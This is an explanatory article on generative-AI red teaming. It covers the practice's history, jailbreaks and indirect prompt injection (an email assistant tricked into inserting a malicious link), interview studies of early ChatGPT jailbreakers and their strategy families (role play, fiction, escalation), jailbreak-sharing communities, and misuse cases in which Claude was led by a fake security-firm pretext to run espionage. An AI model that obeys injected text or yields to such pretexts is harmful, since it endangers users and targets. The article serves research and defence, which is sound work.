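# Red teaming of generative AI in practice: who does it, how weaknesses are found, and what automated tools add

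## What red teaming of generative AI is, and what people believe about it

Red teaming of generative AI is the practice of attacking an AI model, or a product built on one, to find its failures before somebody else does. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video, and the usual target is a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, a hired security firm, volunteers at a public event or crowdworkers paid by the task. They use the system as a hostile user would, or as an ordinary user who might trigger a failure by accident, then record what goes wrong and report it to people who can fix it.

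### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal use of the term to the US military of the 1960s, when red stood for the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be right, since the first is about the colours and the second is about the name. The meaning had widened by 2003, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. The board described red teams as groups that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions by playing the enemy, arguing as devil's advocate or giving independent advice. It also warned that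 such teams fail when they lose their independence, or when they are so far removed from decision-making that nobody acts on their findings.

Computer security adopted red teaming early. Majumdar and colleagues write that the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems, and that organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. These teams tried to get in as a real intruder would, through a software flaw, an unlocked door or a gullible employee, and then reported how they did it.

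Red teams for generative AI may still look for ways into the software, but increasingly they provoke the model into hateful, biased or false replies so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

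There is no settled definition of AI red teaming. "Nobody seems to agree on what it actually means," writes the security consultant Stephens in *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*. He reserves the term for attacks on real applications that contain AI, so coaxing a bare model into saying bad things would not count. Majumdar and colleagues take a broader view and want red teams to question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. Most of the work called AI red teaming can be defined as structured attempts to make an AI system fail, to find weaknesses that somebody can then fix or weigh.

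### One product and its failures

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email to explain how Microsoft's red team thinks about attacks. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is everything the customer gets, including the model, the code that fetches messages from the mailbox, the developer's standing instructions, any filters, the login and the window that shows the summary. The distinction matters for judging risk because the same model could be used in a creative-writing tool or a program that summarises patient records, and a failure in the second would do far more damage.

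Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for threatening letters, but a user finds a wording that gets it to draft one to a neighbour anyway. This is a jailbreak, and the user is the attacker.

Now suppose the user is innocent, and a scammer sends them an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to put a malicious link in its summary. The user asks for the summary and clicks the link. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect here because the text is in a message that the model reads. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the scammer's email all reach the model as text, and language models often fail to separate instructions from material they are only supposed to process.

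The scammer can do more with an assistant that can also send mail or open files. Software that acts for its user in this way is called an agent. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "agent hijacking" in its description of *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a code base for testing agents. The term refers to an indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

The damage can take two forms. A security failure gives somebody access or control that they should not have, for example when the link installs malware or the assistant passes private messages to a stranger. A harmful output is content that is itself damaging, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. The threatening letter is a harmful output, though it involves no leak or break-in. Harmful outputs can also occur without an attacker. A grieving user who asks the assistant for help replying to a condolence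 note may get something cruel. Because of cases like this, Bullwinkel and colleagues have their team play ordinary users as well as adversaries.

### Why the same input can fail once and succeed the next time

Conventional software mostly returns the same output for the same input. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process for the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks something other than the most likely option. One early pick can change the rest of the reply, so the email assistant may refuse to write the threatening letter on Monday but write it on Tuesday in response to an identical request.

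This favours an attacker who keeps trying. If an input succeeds with probability *p* on a single try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An input that works one time in a hundred has about a 39 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 tries, and about a 98 per cent chance in 392.

The second of those figures comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which also tested the effect of repeated attempts. The team sent 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation, undisguised, to a small chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In the earlier evaluation, with one reply per request, 31 per cent of the requests had succeeded. With 50 replies per request at a high temperature, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the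 earlier evaluation had reached 88 per cent, although the two teams did not use identical scorers (a scorer is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure). The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Llama 2 is an old model, some of the requests are hardly harmful (one asks for tips on dating apps), and a scorer that sometimes errs has 50 chances to do so on each request. But the increase is about what the formula predicts.

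In experiments by the US government's AI testing centre, repeated attempts also raised the average success rate of hijacking attacks on agents from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software. NIST, the centre's parent body, lists testing over multiple attempts among the ways to get more realistic results.

### How it differs from a benchmark and a penetration test

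A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the replies. Every model gets the same inputs, so a developer can compare two models, or one model before and after a change. But a benchmark measures only the harms its makers had already thought of, and red teamers look for the others. For the email assistant, a benchmark might hold several hundred requests for abusive letters, but probably only a person trying out the product would notice that the summary window presents a stranger's link as if the assistant recommended it. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. Red teaming takes much more human effort, and its findings can be added to the next benchmark.

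The two also support different conclusions. A red team needs only one success to show that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that use, which they call an "existence proof", but object when people turn a tally of successes into an attack success rate and then compare the rates. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and an older method on 31 per cent, against the same model. But the new method had drawn 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the older method got a single reply, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

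Scoring errors distort the comparison further. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems both fail on half of all attempts, and a scorer judges 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. Yet the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent, because the scorer misses failures in one system and counts acceptable replies as failures in the other.

Some people want red teaming to do more than prove that a weakness exists, which takes only one successful attack. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes the primary objective as coverage, a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface". This is much harder, because no number of failed attacks proves that the rest of the surface is sound. According to the paper, the field also has no coherent theory of how much searching would be enough.

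A penetration test is narrower than red teaming. The owner of a computer system authorises specialists to break into it and report the weaknesses they find. For the email assistant, they would test the login, the servers and the permissions on the mailbox, but not whether the assistant writes threatening letters. SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, distinguishes the two by repeatability, since a conventional exploit works the same way each time and an adversarial prompt may not. But Stephens thinks AI red teaming mostly resembles ordinary application testing, with some new ways to fail. In practice, the boundary depends on the team. A red team can run a penetration test as part of its work, but a penetration test alone will miss most harmful outputs.

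### Four common beliefs

The trade press, vendors and policy documents describe how AI systems break in fairly consistent terms. Vendors have something to sell, so their pages are evidence that a belief is circulating, not that it is true.

Some people believe that breaking a model takes mathematics or code. SC Media says an AI red teamer needs expertise in machine-learning architecture, adversarial machine-learning techniques and the behaviour of transformers, the network design behind most current language models. IBM's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments* makes a similar sales pitch, that testers who understand "algorithms, data handling and model interpretation" can better anticipate vulnerabilities. Gradient-based attacks make the belief plausible because they require code to compute derivatives through a neural network. If only specialists can do the damage, the pool of attackers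 is small, and a company should recruit its red team from machine-learning laboratories.

People also tend to assume that red teaming means attacking the model. CybersecTools, a directory of security products, tells buyers that "the attack surface is the prompt and the model's own reasoning" rather than code paths and ports. The testing firm Cobalt begins its definition with "stress-testing AI models", though it later mentions applications and networks. A product team that accepted the narrower definition could buy a well-tested model and think most of the testing was done.

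Some people also hope that a tool can find the weaknesses by itself. CybersecTools lists 43 AI red-teaming tools, 40 of them commercial, and one entry reads "Autonomous AI red teaming platform using adversarial agent swarms". In *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*, on a community blog of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the contributors nramanan and sdrolia write that automated red teaming "emerges as the solution". In *Automated Red Teaming for AI*, Check Point promises to find failures "that traditional testing can't". None of these sellers claims outright that a buyer can do without people, but a hurried buyer could easily get that impression.

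The remaining belief is that a red-team exercise certifies a system as safe. Hardly anyone states this outright, but Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Red Teaming?* comes closest, claiming that an AI red team "ensures that AI systems are designed and developed securely". President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers of models that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. The order did not require models to pass those tests, but Gillespie and colleagues take it as a sign that the government had come to treat red teaming as an assurance of safety. Some critics dismiss the practice as "security theater".

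## How the first people to attack ChatGPT worked

Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. Few of them did this for a living, because formal red teams for language models barely existed yet. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were attacking ChatGPT and similar models at the time. The study describes in detail how people find jailbreaks by hand, so it is a good test of whether breaking a model takes mathematics or code.

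### The interviews

The researchers held the interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee who else they should talk to, a method known as snowball sampling. After the first interview, they also asked people to share their screen and attack a model live. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, or just under an hour per person.

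The participants included senior research scientists, an associate professor, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. Eight had a doctorate, and two gave high school as their highest education.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology that suits subjects nobody has described yet. Researchers start without a hypothesis and build an explanation from what people tell them. The team first tagged more than 2,000 passages in the interview transcripts, using 265 short tags such as "frustration" or "strategy: distraction". They then grouped the tags into 16 categories and worked out how these relate, asking what drives the activity, what people do, which circumstances affect it and what results from it. Finally, they chose a central category and arranged the others around it. With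 this method, interviewing can stop once new conversations no longer change the categories.

This method can show that a way of working exists, but not how common it is. The paper therefore gives few counts and instead uses words with fixed ranges, such as "most" for more than 14 participants and "many" for 7 to 13. The analysis also depends on the judgement of the people reading the transcripts. After tagging three interviews, the two original researchers invited one of the interviewees to become an author. This was apparently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list as a participant. He presumably understood the activity better than an outsider would, but he was also helping to define something he took part in.

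### From a question to a working jailbreak

An attack usually began with a question or a game. One participant would wonder whether the model would do a particular thing, then spend an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error". Others set a target for themselves or their friends, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead. Having a target helped one participant, who found it hard to think of anything worth doing with the model but was "full of ideas" as soon as somebody supplied a goal.

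When a first attempt failed, attackers often got their next idea from the model's reply. One participant wanted a fight between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Drax from Marvel comics. When that didn't work, they asked for a story in which the two sit down in the woods and discuss their feelings. The model wrote it, and the participant liked it better than the fight they had wanted. Goals could change during an attack, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the attack succeeded.

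Attackers mostly chose the next variation by intuition. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, published by NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, describes two such choices. A red teamer who senses that the model is about to refuse may back off or open a new chat, and one who senses that it is about to give in will keep pushing with small changes. Inie and colleagues call this planning while doing "reflection-in-action", a term from the philosopher Donald Schön. They also point out that these problems have no clear stopping rule, so the attacker stops when the output seems good enough.

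It was sometimes unclear whether an attack had worked. If a chatbot appears to reveal its hidden instructions, the attacker usually can't tell whether the text is genuine or invented. One participant solved this by building a test version with hidden instructions they had written themselves, including an answer the model was never supposed to give. They could then compare the output with that answer.

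Most of the participants who did this for fun estimated that each attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or up to a day if they planned to write an article about it. Most kept poor records, and many thought they should be more organised. One described their notes as "a jumbled mess", and another saved examples in phone notes and in discussion threads on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Poor records are a problem because a developer needs the exact input and output to reproduce a failure.

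A few worked more systematically. One participant scored models in a spreadsheet. Another came close to building a benchmark by drawing up a grid of attributes, such as race, gender and age, against angles of attack, then testing the combinations to see where the model was most likely to fail.

Even a well-documented prompt might not work for long. Developers could read the same public posts as everyone else, and participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next during the study. One participant noticed that the usual prompt injections failed against a model from Anthropic, and wondered whether the technique would turn out to have lasted only from early to late 2022. Prompt injection lasted much longer than that, although many of the specific wordings stopped working.

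Some participants complained that the repairs were making the models bland, and one called the result an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". Another worried that if developers made invented facts rare enough, users would stop looking for them.

### Why engineers talked about magic

Six participants called this activity prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and four called it prompt injection. Individual participants also suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The study's title comes from a participant who compared the opening prompt, which sets the scene, to summoning a demon, and later prompts to bending the demon to your will.

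Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying that more senior interviewees were more likely to bring up the arcane. The paper gives no figures for this, so it is best treated as her impression.

The comparison to magic makes practical sense because an engineer normally knows what a tool does before using it, while someone attacking a language model has to experiment. A change of wording may do nothing, or it may change everything. One participant therefore rejected the word "toolbox" and preferred "pile of powders and potions". The same person thought that talking about magic reminded people that they were playing with something they didn't understand and shouldn't believe their own hype. Inie and colleagues call this the "alchemist mindset", which means mixing things and keeping what works without claiming to know much about why it works.

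Some participants still looked for explanations. One wrote to the model formally and without spelling mistakes, thinking that sloppy questions on the internet tend to get sloppy answers and that the model had learned this pattern. Others exploited the way a model splits text into tokens, the word fragments it processes, or entered tables of numbers that matched the dimensions of the network. Technical knowledge helped some participants, but many of the attacks in the study needed only ordinary language.

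The strongest evidence against the belief that these attacks require mathematics comes from a professional whose team began with an algorithmic framework from academic research, of the kind used in earlier attacks on machine learning. For the next systems, the team started over with conversation, doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months". The participant explained that the old tools suited models that output a number, and the team now needed tools for models that output text. This is one person's account of one team.

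Inie and colleagues report that a later user study with 92 people also found that people without training in computing could write effective jailbreaks, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Inie goes further in her interview with Dolan, saying that anybody with a computer and a decent command of written language can hack any language model. Her own study can't establish that, because she and her colleagues picked people known for succeeding.

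### Five families of strategy

Inie and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which they grouped into five families. For example, a customer might want a bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer in a new detective novel, although its instructions forbid it to.

Language strategies change the form of a request but not its aim. The customer might ask for the plot as a database table with a column for each character's crimes. A safeguard that recognises a spoiler in an English sentence may miss one in a table. The paper also counts prompt injection as a language strategy. Smaller changes of style, such as capital letters or a more formal tone, count too.

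An attacker using rhetorical strategies tries to persuade the model as if it were a person. The customer could start with an innocent question about the butler and ask for a little more each time. One participant did this with paper clips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paper clips. The model first suggested building a factory and finding buyers. It usually described converting all matter on Earth only after the participant had asked for larger and larger quantities.

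An attacker can also use a possible-worlds strategy, which means describing a world where the usual rules don't apply. The customer might ask what the chatbot would tell people in a town where everybody has already finished the novel. One participant had a model act as an imaginary computer and asked it to open a website that didn't exist. When the model replied that it couldn't find the site, the participant told it to imagine that the site was working.

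Fictionalising strategies use a familiar genre or character. The customer could ask for a ballad about the murderer's trial, much as one participant got instructions for raising the dead by requesting a poem. These strategies are hard to distinguish from possible worlds. According to the paper, possible worlds involve different ethics or physics while fiction borrows existing forms, but the town full of readers could also be the setting of a short story.

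Stratagems exploit how the system runs. A user might regenerate a reply, start a new chat or ask the chatbot itself how to phrase the question. Regenerating repeatedly makes use of the randomness in the replies, but it can also produce misleading statistics. One participant described people who generate 100 replies to a single prompt, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is "12% toxic".

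The families are easier to tell apart in a list than in use, because one message can combine several. The paper doesn't claim that its list is complete, and it predicts that many of the techniques will go out of date.

### The role of online communities

Most of these attackers had no formal team, but they constantly borrowed ideas from one another. One participant thought the whole scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who shared ideas in group chats and built on one another's. Others used Reddit, Discord and Slack, and professional red teamers from different employers had their own invitation-only Slack. Participants were careful to give credit. One, who had written a widely read blog post on jailbreaks, insisted that most of its examples were other people's work.

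Some sharing of jailbreaks soon became more organised. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Voters could change their votes later, so a prompt could lose support when it stopped working. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Hobbyists are still among the main producers of jailbreaks, according to *Blind Compliance* (2026), and they often present their work as setting the model free.

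A jailbreak that circulates online doesn't necessarily work. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9 per cent of the jailbreaks in its collection first appeared on Discord, but attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8 per cent of the time. Attacks from Reddit and GitHub succeeded even less often, at 2.1 and 1.3 per cent. An attacker therefore needs some way to tell which posts are worth copying, rather than copying whatever is popular.

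*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how people make that choice in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player protects an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to trick the models that guard other accounts. The game shows players the full text of every attack on their account and whether it succeeded. The study analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 and compared the attacks each player received with similar ones circulating at the same time that never reached that player.

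When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent for matched attacks the player hadn't received. Players rarely reused near misses, in which the model's reply began with the winning phrase but went on to say something else. Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking. Of the successful hijacks, which made the model grant access directly, 23.2 per cent used texts that the attacker had first received from someone else.

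Defenders in the same records also learned. Players who came back within a week of a breach changed their defence in 78 per cent of cases. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks of the same type against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Inie's participants described a similar cycle with ChatGPT, in which publishing an attack helped other attackers and also helped the developer fix the weakness. But Tensor Trust rewards players for attacking and gives them their opponents' texts, so people elsewhere probably copy at a different rate.

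### How well the definition holds

Inie and colleagues define red teaming of language models by five traits: it seeks out limits, is non-malicious, is manual, is a team effort and involves the alchemist mindset. Only four of the 28 participants called their own work "red teaming". The researchers chose the term afterwards, and some of the traits reflect the researchers' choices as much as the interviews.

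The limit-seeking trait is hard to dispute, since the researchers were looking for people who deliberately provoked models into abnormal output. The collaboration between attackers is also real, and data from Tensor Trust support it, but snowball sampling probably exaggerates it. This method finds new interviewees through recommendations from earlier ones, so it mostly reaches attackers who know each other and was unlikely to reach someone who broke models alone and never posted about it.

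The study describes red teaming as manual because it focused on people crafting prompts. It cites automated attacks only to exclude them, although other researchers were already using one language model to attack another in 2022. Derczynski, a co-author, later created garak, a scanner that automates such tests. The interviews show that people could find jailbreaks by hand, but not how much of the work was automated elsewhere.

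*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found a very different approach in interviews with 22 people who build or use datasets of attacks. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about success rates, coverage and variety. Nineteen worked with single-turn attacks, so their tests would not cover the slow escalation in the paper-clip conversation. One disliked rewriting prompts because it seemed to contribute little to the technology.

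But this sample is skewed too. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and the researchers found them through published datasets and code. Whether people describe search at scale or tinkering will naturally depend on whether they build datasets or post screenshots. The two groups are also connected, because amateurs' attacks led to some of the formal research. One dataset builder became interested after seeing Reddit users share their conversations with ChatGPT, and another's team collected forum posts by people discussing how to "tame" a chatbot.

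Nobody seems to have repeated the original interviews with the same kind of participant. Later researchers have studied other groups, such as the industry and academic red teamers in *Organization Matters* (2025). The age of the data is therefore a weakness. Inie and her co-authors first posted the paper in November 2023, and the journal version appeared two years after the last interview. They accept that many of the techniques no longer work on popular models.

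Inie argues in her interview with Dolan that the general strategies have held up well, although individual prompts have not. The paper supports this by pointing to later classifications with similar categories, but its authors made that comparison themselves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides some independent support. It assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers. Of these, 19 used ciphers, and others relied on techniques such as role play and prompt injection. Participants in 2022 were already using all of these techniques.

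The sample was also heavily male. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to take part. Citing earlier research, the researchers suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology. But refusals explain much of the imbalance, because if all 12 had agreed, they would have made up a third of the participants.

In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Over a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. Women made up 26 per cent of this group but 42 per cent of the whole sample, which suggests that the gender imbalance also exists among ordinary users, though it is smaller.

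The last trait, "non-malicious", matters most for security. The participants gave many harmless reasons for their attacks. Many were curious or having fun, some hoped for a job or a viral post, and many worried about what the technology might do. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI didn't have its models under control. Another explained an attack to someone who had shown them a website that generated illustrated children's stories. That person tried the attack, and the site began to produce pictures of beheaded people.

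The researchers concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They also hold that attacks people don't share openly fall outside red teaming, which makes red teamers non-malicious more or less by definition. NVIDIA restates this as "never malicious". That is a safe rule for red teamers but a misleading description of people who jailbreak models.

The survey doesn't settle the matter either. Grosse and Ebert found that entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information were about equally common motives. Their broad definition of jailbreaking includes one respondent who wanted help with a gory scene in a book and another who felt that the chatbot had simply misunderstood. But somebody planning a fraud could also have truthfully answered that they were looking for specific information.

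## What recorded attacks show about real adversaries

Unlike the hobbyists in Inie's study, spies and fraudsters are rarely willing to explain how they work, so researchers have to learn their methods from the traces they leave, such as phishing pages, chat logs and banned accounts. For years before ChatGPT, most research on attacking AI made little use of such traces and relied on the mathematics of neural networks.

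### What a gradient-based attack needs

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. In a program that detects phishing pages, the input might be the colour values of a screenshot and the output a score for how suspicious the page looks. Anyone who has the network's internals can calculate how much the score would change if a given input number changed slightly. The list of these sensitivities, one per input number, is the gradient. For a small change *δ* to an input *x*:

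score(*x* + *δ*) ≈ score(*x*) + gradient · *δ*

An attacker who wants a lower score slightly changes each number in the input in the direction that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Developers train networks with much the same calculation, but they adjust the network instead of the input.

The method is much faster than guessing because one calculation covers every number in an image, and even a small colour screenshot contains over a million. It can produce an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a completely different score. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

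Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A well-known method called GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, then tries many of them and keeps the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied GCG to a malware detector and found that trying more candidates at each step takes more computation but soon stops helping much.

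The attacker therefore needs computing power and access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their main models. The attacker can try to get around this by computing the attack on an open model and hoping it also works on the closed one.

Gradient-based attacks became popular in research partly because they are a demanding test of a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), researchers tested nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference and bypassed seven of them. Some defences made the gradient useless to standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool. This is a good reason to test defences with gradient-based attacks, but it isn't evidence of what criminals do.

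### A hundred phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared research on attacks and defences with what security companies were seeing. They reviewed 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 per cent tested on images, 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20 per cent included experiments on real systems.

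They then searched a security company's records for adversarial examples. The company's detector scores web pages based on their appearance, including their logos. It is not a generative system, and attackers can't manipulate it through conversation.

In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave 9,174 of them a score too uncertain to act on automatically. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples. They viewed 4,600 pages before reaching 100 candidates, then stopped.

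The attackers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar distortions for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Some of the attackers may still have used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that the only way to be certain would be to ask them. The sample also came from the pages with uncertain scores, so an attack that worked perfectly would have been confidently scored as harmless and never reached an analyst. The researchers chose candidates by eye, so they could easily have missed changes too faint to see.

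But the pages show that a defence can pass the academic test and still fail in practice. A detector trained to withstand tiny changes to the pixels may fail to flag a page with no logo.

A later and much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, had mostly similar results. It used 451,000 real phishing sites and found attackers removing logos and imitating harmless ones. It also found attacks aimed directly at the detectors' processing steps, so some phishers may know more about these systems than the 100 pages suggest.

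Phishers also have to fool the person who opens the page. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Most of the pages the security company supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of them. Other pages deceived most participants, including IT experts. A phisher with limited time may do better to copy a bank's page more carefully than to compute gradients to evade a detector.

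An attack without gradients can still take skill. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector on every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and made their last submission after 42 days. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, probably sent by a program. The winners considered building a model to imitate the detectors, a standard research technique, but it would have taken too many queries. Instead, they relied on their detailed knowledge of HTML, the code web pages are written in.

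### What people type into chatbots

The largest collection of ordinary users' attacks on generative systems comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities. They searched two public datasets of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that users had tried without being asked to.

The team took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged and sent the users' prompts to a small model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful reply, read about 200 of them, and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and new ones, and found 105,438 instances. The team grouped instances with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

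The most common tactics were changes of style, format, genre or context, much like those in Inie's study. Less familiar ones included putting a content warning before the harmful text, blaming the model in advance for refusing, and disguising the harm as humour. The average prompt combined about six tactics.

The figure of 5,688 clusters depends heavily on how finely the software sorts tactics. Inie and her colleagues, sorting by hand, identified 35 techniques for a similar range of behaviour. PAIR, an automated method that uses a language model to write attacks and revise them after each reply, produced only 162 clusters, but from 400 prompts. The users' collection was 40 times as large, so it would be expected to contain more variety. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, and it was 6.3 for the users and 4.6 for PAIR.

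The filtering also excluded attacks that the moderation software missed and attacks that failed against the small model, so the prompts can't show how often people attack chatbots or how often those attacks succeed.

To test whether the tactics worked on stronger models, the researchers had a language model combine tactics from the collection and apply them to 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4, at least one attack succeeded for 79.9 per cent of the requests, after an average of 8.6 tries. PAIR did about as well, at 78.6 per cent.

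GCG was competitive on some small open models, scoring 89.9 per cent on Vicuna, but it scored only 51.6 per cent on another. The researchers report no GCG results for the closed GPT models. GCG's attacks were also mostly gibberish, which a filter could spot far more easily than the attacks built from users' tactics. On a standard measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, GCG's attacks scored in the thousands, while those built from users' tactics scored about eight or nine.

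### Spies with a cover story

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports provide more direct evidence about malicious users than chat logs do, because the people they describe were trying to steal, spy or deceive.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented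 Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a cybersecurity firm that was testing its clients' defences. This was a good cover story because a hired tester and an intruder may ask for exactly the same thing. The operation was technically ambitious, but the hobbyists of 2022 would have recognised its central deception.

Google has seen similar pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group linked to China that told Gemini, Google's model, to act as an expert in the security of routers and similar devices. The group then made up a research project to explain why it wanted help finding flaws in them.

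The same report describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones. It contains a ready-made jailbreak prompt that assigns Gemini a harmless role to get past its safeguards, so no human attacker has to type one. The program then sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and taps the locations given in the response.

Attackers put a good deal of engineering into getting access to AI services. Google found them using scripts that automatically open premium accounts, get past bot checks and cancel before paying. Other tools pool accounts from several AI companies, so that losing one to a ban matters less. Some attackers steal access instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who took a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

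Some of these people had little technical skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who could write only basic code but sold ransomware made with Claude. Anthropic later reviewed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. How well they orchestrate the models and tools they use matters more.

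### Automated attacks in 2026

Most of these cases involve using AI to attack something else. But by 2026 attackers were also automating attacks on AI systems themselves.

The clearest example is model extraction, in which somebody sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world, but it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups. In a September report, Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Extraction needs no jailbreak if the questions are harmless, so a red team that tests only for forbidden outputs would miss it.

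Criminals also attacked the software around the models. In March, the group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models from different companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP planted code in several such projects to steal passwords and access keys. Other attackers distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. Anthropic lists prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

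Google, which sells a frontier model, reported in May that attackers had not yet found a "breakthrough" way past the core security of such models. This suggests that attackers often found it easier to go through the surrounding software. Jailbreaks had not stopped working, since the same report describes people using invented personas to get past safeguards.

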